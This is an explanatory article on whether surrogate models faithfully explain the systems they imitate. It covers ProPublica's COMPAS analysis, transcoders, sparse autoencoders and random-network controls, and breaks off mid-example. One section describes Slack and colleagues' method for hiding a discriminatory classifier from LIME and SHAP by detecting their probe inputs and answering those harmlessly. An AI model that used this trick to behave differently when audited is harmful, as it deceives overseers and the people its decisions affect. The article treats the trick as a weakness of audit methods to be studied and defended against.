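ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression fitted to the COMPAS scores of 6,172 people in Broward County, Florida, out of 18,610 whose scores the news organisation obtained. The regression predicted whether a defendant's score was above "low" from sex, age, race, number of earlier offences, type of charge and whether the defendant reoffended within two years. The weight for Black defendants was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a score above "low" by about 1.6.

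ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. The figure holds for one reference case, a man aged 25 to 45 with no earlier offences who faces a felony charge and doesn't reoffend. The regression gives him an 18% chance of a higher score if he is white and 26% if he is Black. The relative difference is smaller for defendants who are likely to score high anyway.

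ProPublica's regression is a surrogate for COMPAS, and its weight for race describes the surrogate. ProPublica correctly stated that race was "quite predictive" of a higher score, but the regression does not show whether race, or something that stands in for it, raises the score inside COMPAS. The formula that Northpointe published for its violence score has no term for race.

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argued that the apparent effect of race could come from age. Northpointe's guide gives the violence score as a weighted sum in which only age and age at first arrest lower the score. Someone who was first arrested recently and has the lowest value on every other term should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. If the formula were linear in age, these lowest scores would lie on a straight line when plotted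 against age.

The lowest scores fall steeply with age among the young and more slowly later. For the general reoffending score, Rudin and colleagues estimated a drop of 0.056 points per year up to about age 33, 0.032 per year up to about 50, and 0.021 per year after that.

Such a curve can produce an apparent effect of race because Black defendants in Broward County were younger than white defendants, with a median age of 27 compared with 33. ProPublica's regression sorted age into three bands (under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45), so it could not account for age differences within a band. Suppose COMPAS depended on age alone, and all the Black defendants in the middle band were 31 and all the white defendants were 35. On the estimated curve, the Black defendants would score 0.17 points higher, and the regression would attribute that gap to race.

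The 2018 paper says that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age, which doesn't match the three age bands in ProPublica's table. The published version, *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), says instead that ProPublica assumed "a specific form for age" that appears to be incorrect. The objection still holds, since bands can also get the shape of the curve wrong.

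To find out how much race adds to predictions of the scores, Rudin and colleagues subtracted the estimated age curve from the scores and trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race. Including race reduced the typical error for the general score by only 1.5 to 2.7%. For every model that used race, they found another that was almost as accurate without it. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

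This evidence is weaker than it looks because a model can predict well without the variable that causes the output. In the example with two inputs, a surrogate without x₁ still had an R-squared of 0.90, although x₁ was the only cause of the output. A model without race may do well because criminal history carries much of the same information. Rudin and colleagues also repeated ProPublica's regression with the same age bands and found a slightly larger weight for race, 0.521. A regression with a curved age term would test their explanation more directly than a comparison of errors.

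Both sides also lacked many of the variables. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on drug use, and they suspected that both groups of items were closely related to race. One item is about how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above minimum wage. Age, race and criminal history can all act as proxies for such answers in a regression that omits them. Rudin and colleagues raised this objection to other attempts to explain COMPAS from ProPublica's data. They tried to avoid the problem by using the lowest scores to isolate the effect of age, but this only works if some people at most ages have the lowest value on every missing item.

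ProPublica also had evidence of unequal treatment that didn't depend on the regression. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS gave a medium or high score to 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Rudin and colleagues replied that a rule using only age, which predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under, also makes this mistake more often for Black defendants, by about 10 percentage points. So age may account for some of the gap, but that rule doesn't reproduce all of it.

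Northpointe used a different definition of fairness to reject each of ProPublica's claims of racial bias. It told Rudin and colleagues that they had mistaken an informal description in a guide for practitioners for the full technical one, and that the guide was not meant to cover transformations of variables. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) point out that the informal description was an equation. They take the reply to mean that COMPAS may well transform age in a non-linear way, as they had conjectured.

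Northpointe also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relation between criminal history and the score. Their earlier finding that criminal history mattered surprisingly little may therefore have come partly from using the wrong variable.

Outsiders were not even sure how many variables COMPAS used. When a study described it as having 137 inputs, equivant objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most items on the questionnaire concern a defendant's needs and don't enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues put the number of inputs to the violence score at 26 or fewer.

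Outsiders still didn't know COMPAS's weights, exactly how it treated age, or how it combined separate answers into one term. They also didn't know the reasons for particular scores. One defendant with 40 earlier charges had the lowest possible violence score, and outsiders can't tell from the public records whether someone entered the wrong data or the formula gave those charges little weight. Northpointe says that the agencies using COMPAS have full access to its logic, but defendants in Wisconsin learned only that the calculation was proprietary. By 2020 the company was trying to publish the model under a patent. Rudin and colleagues admit that nobody can verify their own hypotheses until outsiders can check the formula.

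### Classifiers that deceive LIME and SHAP

Being able to query a model doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Changing variables independently creates combinations that rarely occur in reality, and a model may behave differently on them. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest owner could exploit this difference.

They started with a classifier *f* that discriminates completely, for instance by rating defendants as high-risk if and only if they are African American. They added a harmless classifier ψ, which decides by some variable unrelated to race. Then they created altered versions of real cases in the way that LIME and SHAP do, and trained a detector to tell the altered cases from the real ones. The combined classifier is

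$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The detector can tell altered cases from real ones fairly easily. LIME, as Slack and colleagues ran it, adds random noise to every variable. Even a two-dimensional plot of the COMPAS data shows that the altered cases are distributed very differently from the real ones. SHAP replaces some of a person's values with typical values from elsewhere in the data, which also produces odd combinations.

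As a result, real defendants get the discriminatory decision, while most of the queries from LIME and SHAP go to the harmless classifier. Slack and colleagues tried this on the COMPAS data, on crime rates in 1,994 communities, and on 1,000 German loan applicants, where the hidden criterion was sex. They report that neither method flagged the sensitive variable as important for any test case.

In such a case, LIME's formula may closely fit the outputs for the altered cases, because the harmless classifier produced them. A fidelity score that the researcher computes on those cases would then be high, even though the explanation is wrong for every real person. The experiment relied on deliberate deception, so it doesn't show that LIME fails this way on ordinary networks. But networks can behave arbitrarily on unfamiliar inputs, so a milder version of the problem could arise unintentionally.

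*SHLIME* (2025) aims to defeat the attack and reproduces Slack and colleagues' COMPAS results for reference. One defence is to generate altered cases that no detector can tell from real ones. However, realistic cases preserve the correlations in the real data, so the original difficulty remains. If two inputs never differ in real life, only an unrealistic case can show which one the network uses.

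### Comparing what two models respond to

A surrogate that uses the wrong variables should show up when researchers apply the same attribution method to both models. A measure called ShapGAP does this with SHAP values:

$$\mathrm{ShapGAP}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|S_f(x_i)-S_g(x_i)\|$$

Here *S* lists how much each input contributes to the output of the network *f* or the surrogate *g*. When both inputs equal 1, the network that returns x₁ outputs 1, and its surrogate 0.95x₂ outputs nearly the same value, 0.95. If SHAP varies the inputs independently, the contributions are (1, 0) for the network and (0, 0.95) for the surrogate, which are a distance of 1.38 apart.

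In tests on breast-cancer and credit data, logistic regressions agreed with the original model's answers more often than small decision trees did, but had much larger ShapGAPs. Choosing a surrogate by label agreement would therefore have favored the one whose contributions were further from the original's. The distance means little unless the two models' outputs are on the same scale, though a variant that compares only the direction of the two lists of contributions is less sensitive to differences in scale. ShapGAP also depends on SHAP values being right, and Slack and colleagues showed that they can be wrong.

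### Open language models as stand-ins for closed ones

A similar comparison is possible between language models. Many companies offer their models only through an interface that returns text and, at most, the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Researchers outside these companies therefore often study the internals of an open model and hope the findings apply to a closed one. The open model is an unusual second model because nobody trained it to imitate the closed one.

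Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this practice on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The main test used 3,270 prompts, each with a passage and a yes-or-no question about it. They reduced each answer to a single number, the log-odds:

$$\ell(x)=\log P(\text{yes})-\log P(\text{no})$$

Then they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how much the log-odds changed, which is that sentence's *attribution*. They compared models in pairs at four levels, using the squared correlation *r*², which is 1 when one model's values are an exact linear function of the other's.

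| Level | What the comparison covers | Median *r*² |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Log-odds of the answer | 0.72 |
| Attribution | Change in log-odds after each deletion | 0.45 |
| Mechanistic | Size of the internal response to a deletion | 0.84 |
| Mechanistic | Direction of that response | 0.20 |
| Cross-level | One model's attention against another's attributions | 0.002 |

The prediction and attribution figures cover all eleven models, but the mechanistic figures cover only five open models because they require access to activations. For pairs of one open and one closed model, which matter most in practice, the medians were 0.67 for predictions and 0.40 for attributions.

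A little geometry explains the difference between size and direction. The log-odds equal the dot product of the model's final activation with a fixed vector *v*, which points from "no" towards "yes". If a deletion changes the final activation by Δz, the attribution is

$$\Delta\ell=\|\Delta z\|\,\|v\|\cos(\Delta z,v)$$

A small change along *v* can shift the answer, while even a large change at right angles to *v* has no effect on it. Deleting a sentence tends to disturb two models by similar amounts, but how far the disturbance points towards "yes" or "no" differs much more between them.

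Attention patterns were even more alike across models than the sizes of the responses, with a median *r*² of 0.90, but they were almost useless for predicting which deletions would change another model's answer. So two models can have very similar attention patterns and still rely on different sentences.

The gap between 0.72 and 0.45 suggests that models agree more on the answer than on the reasons for it, though Chlenski and colleagues show that part of the gap comes from pooling questions whose correct answer is yes with those whose correct answer is no. Suppose two models have average log-odds of +2 when the correct answer is yes and −2 when it is no, and their scores vary independently around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the pooled *r*² is 0.64, although the models share nothing beyond the correct answer. Pooling doesn't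 raise the agreement between attributions in this way, because each attribution compares a prompt with a shortened version of itself.

On questions whose correct answer is yes, Chlenski and colleagues found medians of 0.50 for predictions and 0.43 for attributions. On questions whose correct answer is no, the medians were 0.41 and 0.43. Among questions that both models got right, predictions had the lower median in both groups, at 0.21 against 0.56 for yes and 0.20 against 0.51 for no. Chlenski and colleagues treat this comparison only as a diagnostic, because it selects prompts on which the two models' log-odds have the same sign.

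The contrast between predictions and attributions is therefore weaker than it appears from the two headline figures. The low agreement on attributions is not an artefact of the same kind, because the *r*² of 0.45 is well above the 0.175 obtained by shuffling the attributions and well below the 0.913 or more obtained by repeating the measurements. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, the median for attributions fell to 0.17, while the median for predictions stayed at 0.72, so a stand-in that identifies the right sentence may still be poor at identifying the right word within it.

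Some of this disagreement may come from the deletions, since a passage with a missing sentence is an unusual input and models may handle it differently. The study covers only tasks with a fixed set of answers. It leaves out the Claude and GPT-5 families, whose token probabilities aren't available to users.

The accuracy of a second model's predictions also varies widely between prompts, which an average *r*² doesn't show. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open stand-in for GPT-4o, to guess which sentence of a passage influenced GPT-4o most. On the one-third of prompts where a single sentence gave Qwen's answer the strongest support, the guess was right 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the sentence by word overlap and 29% for chance. On the other two-thirds, Qwen's guess was right only 47% of the time. Researchers can tell the two groups apart without looking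 inside GPT-4o, because the support is a property of Qwen's own responses. Selecting the prompts on which the stand-in was most confident in its answer did not improve the guesses in any of the study's twelve pairs of models.

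## Which parts of the explanation come from the second model's own training?

Training can also give the second model structure that the original network lacks. The two models are usually trained on different examples, from different random starting weights and with different penalties. A transcoder is penalized for every active feature, while the MLP it imitates was not penalized for using many units at once. If the penalty leads the transcoder to a sparser method than the network's own, the explanation will describe the sparser method. The network may also have a weakness that the second model lacks, because nothing in the second model's training data triggered it.

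### A feature that memorises one input

Olah extended his absolute-value network to show how a transcoder can add structure that the original network doesn't have. The input *x* is now a list of numbers, most zero and the rest random values between −1 and 1. The network returns the absolute value of each number, using two ReLU units per number as before. When Olah trained a transcoder on these lists, it learned almost exactly the same units as the network.

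He then repeated one particular list throughout the training data:

$$p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$$

In one experiment *p* made up 5% of the data. The network has no special response to *p* and handles its first three entries separately, as it would in any other list. A transcoder that copied this method would need three active features each time *p* came up. One feature that responds to the whole list is cheaper, and Olah's transcoder learned such a feature. A simplified version is

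$$p\;\mathrm{ReLU}(p\cdot x-2)$$

where *p*·*x* is the sum of the first three entries. At *x* = *p* the sum is 3, so the ReLU returns 1 and the feature outputs exactly *p*. A penalty that counts active features falls from 3 to 1. The penalty on strength that Dunefsky and colleagues used would fall from 3 to about 1.7 if every decoder vector had length 1.

The feature rarely causes errors on other lists, because it stays off unless the first three entries add up to more than 2, but it gives wrong answers close to *p*. For the input (0.5, 1, 1), leaving out the zeros, the network returns (0.5, 1, 1). The entries sum to 2.5, so the memorising feature on its own returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Someone who read the transcoder's features would wrongly conclude that the network recognises this combination of entries. The distortion also affected the ordinary features for the three entries, which Olah found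 had rotated slightly so that they stayed off at *p*.

The memorising feature appears only if the training data repeat an input and training penalises the transcoder for active features. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product determined whether the feature formed. If the network itself had memorised *p*, the same feature would be a correct explanation, and language models very likely do memorise some of their data. A researcher can't tell from the transcoder's features alone whether the network memorised *p* or only the transcoder did. Olah built this example by hand and calls his results preliminary, so it shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is.

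Suppose the network in the example had a fault and returned zeros whenever the first three entries were all above 0.9. If each entry is non-zero in one list out of ten, this happens about once in 8 million lists, so a transcoder trained on a million lists would probably never encounter the fault. An explanation based on the transcoder would then describe a network that always computes absolute values correctly, and the transcoder's average error on test data would be very low. The transcoder in Friedman and Song's fact-editing experiment was in a similar position.

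### Comparing local sensitivities

At *p* itself, the network and the memorising feature give the same output, but they respond differently to small changes. The *Jacobian* is a table of these responses, with one row for each output and one column for each input. For the first three entries, the two Jacobians at *p* are

$$J_{\text{network}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad J_{\text{feature}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

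Raising the first entry by 0.1 raises the network's first output by 0.1 and leaves the other two unchanged, whereas the feature raises all three outputs.

Olah therefore tried *Jacobian matching*, which adds the squared differences between the two tables to the transcoder's loss. At *p* this penalty is 6, one for each entry off the diagonal. Computing whole Jacobians for a language model would be far too expensive, so he multiplies both by a random vector *v* and compares the results:

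$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{network}}\,v-J_{\text{feature}}\,v\|^2$$

In the example, let each entry of *v* be +1 or −1 at random. The squared difference is 12 when all three signs agree, which happens in a quarter of cases, and 4 otherwise. The average is 6, the same as for the full comparison.

Olah argues that for a single layer of ReLU units, the Jacobian reveals a lot about the mechanism. It is the sum, over the active units, of each unit's output weights multiplied by its input weights. Reordering the units changes the list of weights but not this sum. In his experiment, Jacobian matching removed the memorising feature, but the features for the three entries remained slightly rotated.

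A transcoder can get around this penalty with a feature that has very large weights and a constant that keeps it barely active. Such a feature changes the Jacobian a great deal but adds almost nothing to a penalty based on how strongly features activate. Olah found that a penalty closer to a count of active features helped.

Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable. Networks seem to store more concepts than they have units by spreading each concept over several units, an arrangement called *superposition*. If one active concept uses ten units, he expects the Jacobian to have one large component for that concept and nine small ones for other things those units help represent. An exact match would force the transcoder to reproduce the small components, which a good explanation should leave out. He recommends moving towards a match but doesn't say how much mismatch is acceptable.

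Another limitation is that a Jacobian describes what a function does near an input, so two mechanisms that compute the same function everywhere also have the same Jacobians. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, proposed *skip transcoders*, which add a linear path from the input straight to the output. A skip transcoder could compute the absolute value as

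$$|x|=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-x$$

For 3 this gives 6 − 3, and for −3 it gives 0 + 3. The network has one active unit for every non-zero number, whereas this version has an active feature only for positive numbers. If positive and negative numbers are equally common, a penalty that counts active features would be half as large for this version. The penalty would therefore favour a method that the network doesn't use, and comparing outputs or Jacobians would never reveal the difference.

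### Transcoder features that copy single neurons

Real transcoders are harder to check than Olah's because nobody knows in advance which features they should learn. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski used the MLP's own units, or *neurons*, as a reference. They examined 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

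In these models, each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a smooth function similar to the ReLU, and multiplies the results. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two directions, one for each sign. They call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder vectors both match those of one neuron with a cosine similarity above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Such matches are not accidents, because the similarity of two random vectors with 2,560 entries, the size used in Gemma 3 4B, typically differs from 0 by only about 0.02.

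With a threshold of 0.7, neuron features made up 4 to 31% of the transcoders' features in the second half of the network. They are active much more often than other features, so they accounted for 14 to 59% of all activations there, and for more than half in 7 of the 13 transcoders. With a threshold of 0.6, they accounted for 38 to 83% of activations at a layer two-thirds of the way through the network. In the later layers, much of a transcoder's output therefore reflects real structure that researchers could have read directly from the neurons.

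The remaining features did worse on three tests, all on a late layer of Gemma 3 4B. In the first, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's, again by cosine similarity. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3, as did its neuron features alone, while the remaining features alone scored about 0.05. Olah's argument about superposition might explain part of this mismatch, but a concept that the network uses should still account for one of the Jacobian's large components. The test covers only small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not check whether larger interventions give the same result.

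Next they trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a close match. In transcoders with about 32,000 features, 94% of neuron features recurred, compared with 9% of the rest. With about a million features, the figures were 91% and 1%. Making the transcoder 32 times larger raised the number of recurring features only from 9,800 to 22,000.

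The third test measured how much each feature changed during training. The encoder vectors of neuron features had a median similarity of about zero to their random starting values, so training had completely changed their direction. For the other features the median was 0.48, and many had barely changed. An explanation that uses one of these barely changed features partly describes the transcoder's random starting values.

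The last two results depend on the type of transcoder. They come from TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained JumpReLU transcoders, where each feature has its own learned threshold. With 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurring features resembled no neuron. Most of the JumpReLU features in use had also moved far from their starting values. Most of the 13 open transcoders use JumpReLU, so it would be premature to dismiss their other features as products of a random start.

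The starting point still has a large effect. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoder vectors of a TopK transcoder along neuron directions, 92% ended up with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. Training from the neuron directions also reached the same loss faster. So two transcoders with equally good reconstructions can describe the same layer in quite different terms.

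Preliminary results were similar for two cross-layer transcoders, which can also merge several steps into one. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron.

### Are the other features any use?

Shabalin and Piotrowski got a lower KL divergence from a replacement model that kept only a few neurons, with a trained linear map added to their output, than from one with transcoders. If the transcoder features that resemble no neuron described something the network uses, the transcoders should have predicted the next word better. Without the map, keeping the strongest 32 to 128 neurons for each token worked badly, and in Gemma 3 4B the fraction of variance unexplained was above 1. Corrections beyond the map improved the reconstruction but not the predictions.

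However, the comparison was uneven because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly to reduce the KL divergence but describe no such training for the open transcoders. Such training also helped the GPT-2 transcoders in the joint review by Lindsey and others, so it may explain some of the neurons' advantage.

A case study of addition in Llama-3.1-8B gives more direct evidence about causes. Earlier research had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer. In a transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write to the same part of the activation. Of these, 63 closely resembled neurons and 24 only loosely. Removing all 87 reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, nearly as large a drop as removing the neurons caused. Removing only the 24 loose matches had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of incomplete training. But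 removing only the 63 close matches left accuracy at 75.2%. Removing the other 24 as well lowered it by almost 45 more points, which is hard to explain if they are only artefacts.

Transcoders clearly did better than neurons at detecting pairs of words. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security", and found the single feature or neuron that best detected each pair. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated that feature or neuron contained the pair. For Gemma 3 4B, the text did so for 75.6% of pairs with transcoder features and almost none with neurons.

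The network may represent the pairs by combinations of neurons, which the transcoder has separated. Or the transcoder may have learned the pairs because they are common in its training text and it can use one feature instead of several, as in Olah's example with the repeated list. The transcoder's training method also affects the result. On Qwen 3 4B, the success rate was 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder and 21.7% for one trained to reconstruct activations from differently sized subsets of its features, although both detected the pairs about equally well by a statistical measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the network represents such features.

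A prompt about the Russian word for "red" gives a better example of untangling. It activated three neurons in Gemma 3 4B that each respond to several unrelated things, whereas the transcoder had features specifically for "red" that combined two to four neurons. The three neurons together may represent something that none of them represents alone, and a list of single neurons would not show this.

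### Training the second model twice

Sparse autoencoders raise the same question about random starting weights. If their features belong to the network, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the starting weights. They matched each feature with one in the other autoencoder and counted it as shared if the encoder and decoder vectors both had a similarity of at least 0.7.

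Two autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, had about 32,000 features each and shared 42% of them. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Longer training increased the overlap, and adding features reduced it.

Paulo and Belrose then trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model. About 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in another autoencoder, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So some features recur reliably and others hardly ever do.

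The features that didn't recur were often easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated names of countries in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. Its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher with only one of the two autoencoders would have found a plausible feature and had no reason to suspect that a different random start would have produced a different one. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a useful way of dividing up activations, rather than a list of the features "truly used" by the model.

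Part of the disagreement comes from the type of autoencoder. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on the strength of active features were more consistent than TopK autoencoders, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller autoencoders had found more than 90% overlap. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) confirmed the difference in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared, comparing only decoder vectors. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With the penalty, only 0.3% were that unstable, but the autoencoder explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

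Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable features matter little. They are active less than half as often as stable ones, and their descriptions tend to mention fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters. To allow for the difference in activity, the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Even then, removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing the stable ones did.

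They also found that unstable features from different runs occupy much the same region of the activation space. A small example shows how this is possible. One autoencoder could describe a three-dimensional region by the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another by

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\quad \tfrac13(2,-1,2),\quad \tfrac13(-1,2,2)$$

Each set has three perpendicular directions that span the whole region. But the highest similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.7 the two autoencoders would be counted as sharing no directions. A curved structure could have the same effect if each run splits it into many features in a different way.

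Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders found the other 80 almost every time, but found those in the plane only about a quarter of the time. An unstable feature can therefore reflect something real without being one of the network's own units of computation. In GPT-2, however, the unstable features effectively span about 60% of the dimensions of the activation space. Any two regions of that size overlap considerably, so a feature's presence in one is weak evidence of what the feature means.

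Retraining reveals only what depends on the random start. A recurring feature could still come from the data or the penalty rather than the network, because both were the same for all 96 autoencoders. Olah's memorising feature, for example, would probably appear in every run, because *p* is in the data each time.

An experiment with artificial data supports this caution. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) mixed 3,200 known features, some common but most rare, into vectors with 100 entries. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them, including JumpReLU, recovered only 7 to 9% of the known features, mainly the most common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. Yet on GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found JumpReLU more stable than TopK. The data are too different for a strict comparison, but the type whose features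 recur most may not find the most true features.

### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

Another control keeps the second model unchanged but gives the network random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same average and spread as the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained vectors for individual tokens and randomised everything else. In a third, they used Pythia as it was before training. For comparison, they fed the trained network fresh noise in place of each token, so that the same word had a different input each time.

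In one experiment, researchers trained autoencoders on activations from trained networks, randomised networks and a noise control, and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature from the passages that activated it most. It then used the description to judge whether marked words in other passages activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. The scores for the trained and randomised networks differed more clearly in smaller models.

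One feature from a fully randomised network was active on the word "Christian". Its description mentioned religion, although two of the three passages listed for the feature were about the fairy tales of Hans Christian Andersen. A network with random weights has learned nothing about religion, but it gives the word "Christian" its own vector, and random layers transform that vector without erasing it. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for the word, and the language model that writes the description adds the religious meaning.

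The feature correctly indicates that the activation carries information about which word is present, but its high score is not evidence of something the network learned. Heap and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to the scores and don't claim that autoencoders fail on trained networks. They found that in later layers, the trained network's features responded to a wider variety of words, while the randomised networks' features still responded to only one or a few. The scores did not reflect this difference.

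Retraining autoencoders also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that stayed stable across training runs fell sharply, although some descriptions still scored well. Measuring stability therefore reveals a failure that can go unnoticed in automatic descriptions.

Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with either the encoder or the decoder restricted to random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a single feature. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts, for instance changing the model's answer for where Paris is to Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

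These close results depend heavily on a lenient version of the restriction, which let decoder vectors move as long as they kept a similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values. That leaves 36% of each vector's squared length free to change, in an autoencoder with over 70,000 features. With a completely fixed decoder, the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one type of autoencoder, and the editing score fell from at least 0.72 to about 0.6 in another, so training the decoder does contribute something. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual measures, and suggest that a new type of autoencoder should have to beat the random versions by a wide margin.

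*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the random network into a formal test. The title alludes to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. Researchers choose a statistic *T*, such as the score of an explanation, and calculate it for the trained network and for *B* randomised ones. The estimated probability of getting such a high value by chance is

$$\hat{p}=\frac{1+\text{number of randomised networks with a value of at least } T}{1+B}$$

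When a test compares the trained network with 99 randomised networks, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. The description scores for the largest Pythia model would probably fail this test, because the randomised networks scored about as well as the trained one.

The same procedure could reveal features that come from the second model's data or penalty, which retraining from another random start can't do. A transcoder for a randomised MLP would be trained on the same repeated inputs, with the same penalty on active features. If it also learned a feature for "social security", finding that feature in the original transcoder would be weak evidence that the trained network treats the two words as a unit.

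## Why can a computation of several steps come out as one step?

A language model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas may reach "Austin" in two steps, by first identifying the state as Texas, or in one step, through a stored direct link from Dallas to Austin. A second model that leaves out Texas can give the right answer every time and still be wrong about how the original network found it. This can happen with the cross-layer transcoder, the kind of second model Ameisen and colleagues used for their attribution graphs.

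### Features that write to many layers

A feature in an ordinary, per-layer transcoder reads the input of one MLP and writes to the output of the same MLP. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder also reads at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for that layer and for each later one. The reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ therefore adds up contributions from features at all layers up to ℓ:

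$$\hat{y}_\ell=\sum_{k\le \ell} W_{k\to\ell}\,a_k$$

Here *a*ₖ lists the activations of the features that read at layer *k*, and *W* holds their decoder vectors for layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared error over all layers together, plus a sparsity penalty.

Cross-layer transcoders are designed to avoid repeating similar features in layer after layer. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in layer 1 that write directly to the later layers. In their comparison of graphs for a capital-city analogy, the average path from prompt to answer was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths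 are easier to read and have fewer places where a missing feature can break them.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that this gives the second model a different causal structure from the original network. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The shorter cross-layer graph doesn't show this mutual reinforcement. If it also happens in the original network, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful.

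### Repeating a feature or computing a new one

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Georg Lange and colleagues distinguish two situations that a cross-layer feature might describe. In *cross-layer superposition*, several layers act like one large MLP, each adding to the same feature without using the others' outputs. In a *multi-step circuit*, a later layer uses an earlier layer's result to compute something new. If the two layers' outputs are nearly at right angles to each other, the earlier layer has probably computed a separate intermediate result.

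Lange and colleagues think the cleanest test is to ablate the link between the layers, which removes the earlier layer's result from the later layer's input and leaves everything else in place. If two layers each read the word "Copenhagen" and each add 0.5 along the same direction, the total is still 1 after the link is cut. In a multi-step circuit, the later layer would lose information it depends on. Removing a whole neuron is less informative, because the output could change whether the layers work separately or in sequence.

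Some real chains probably fall in between. If the second layer amplifies a Copenhagen feature that it reads from the first, cutting the link weakens the feature even though the second layer computes no new concept.

### A network with two known steps

Lange and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that they knew its mechanism. It computes

$$(a\ \mathrm{XOR}\ b)\ \mathrm{AND}\ (c\ \mathrm{XOR}\ d)$$

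where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer, layer 0, has four neurons:

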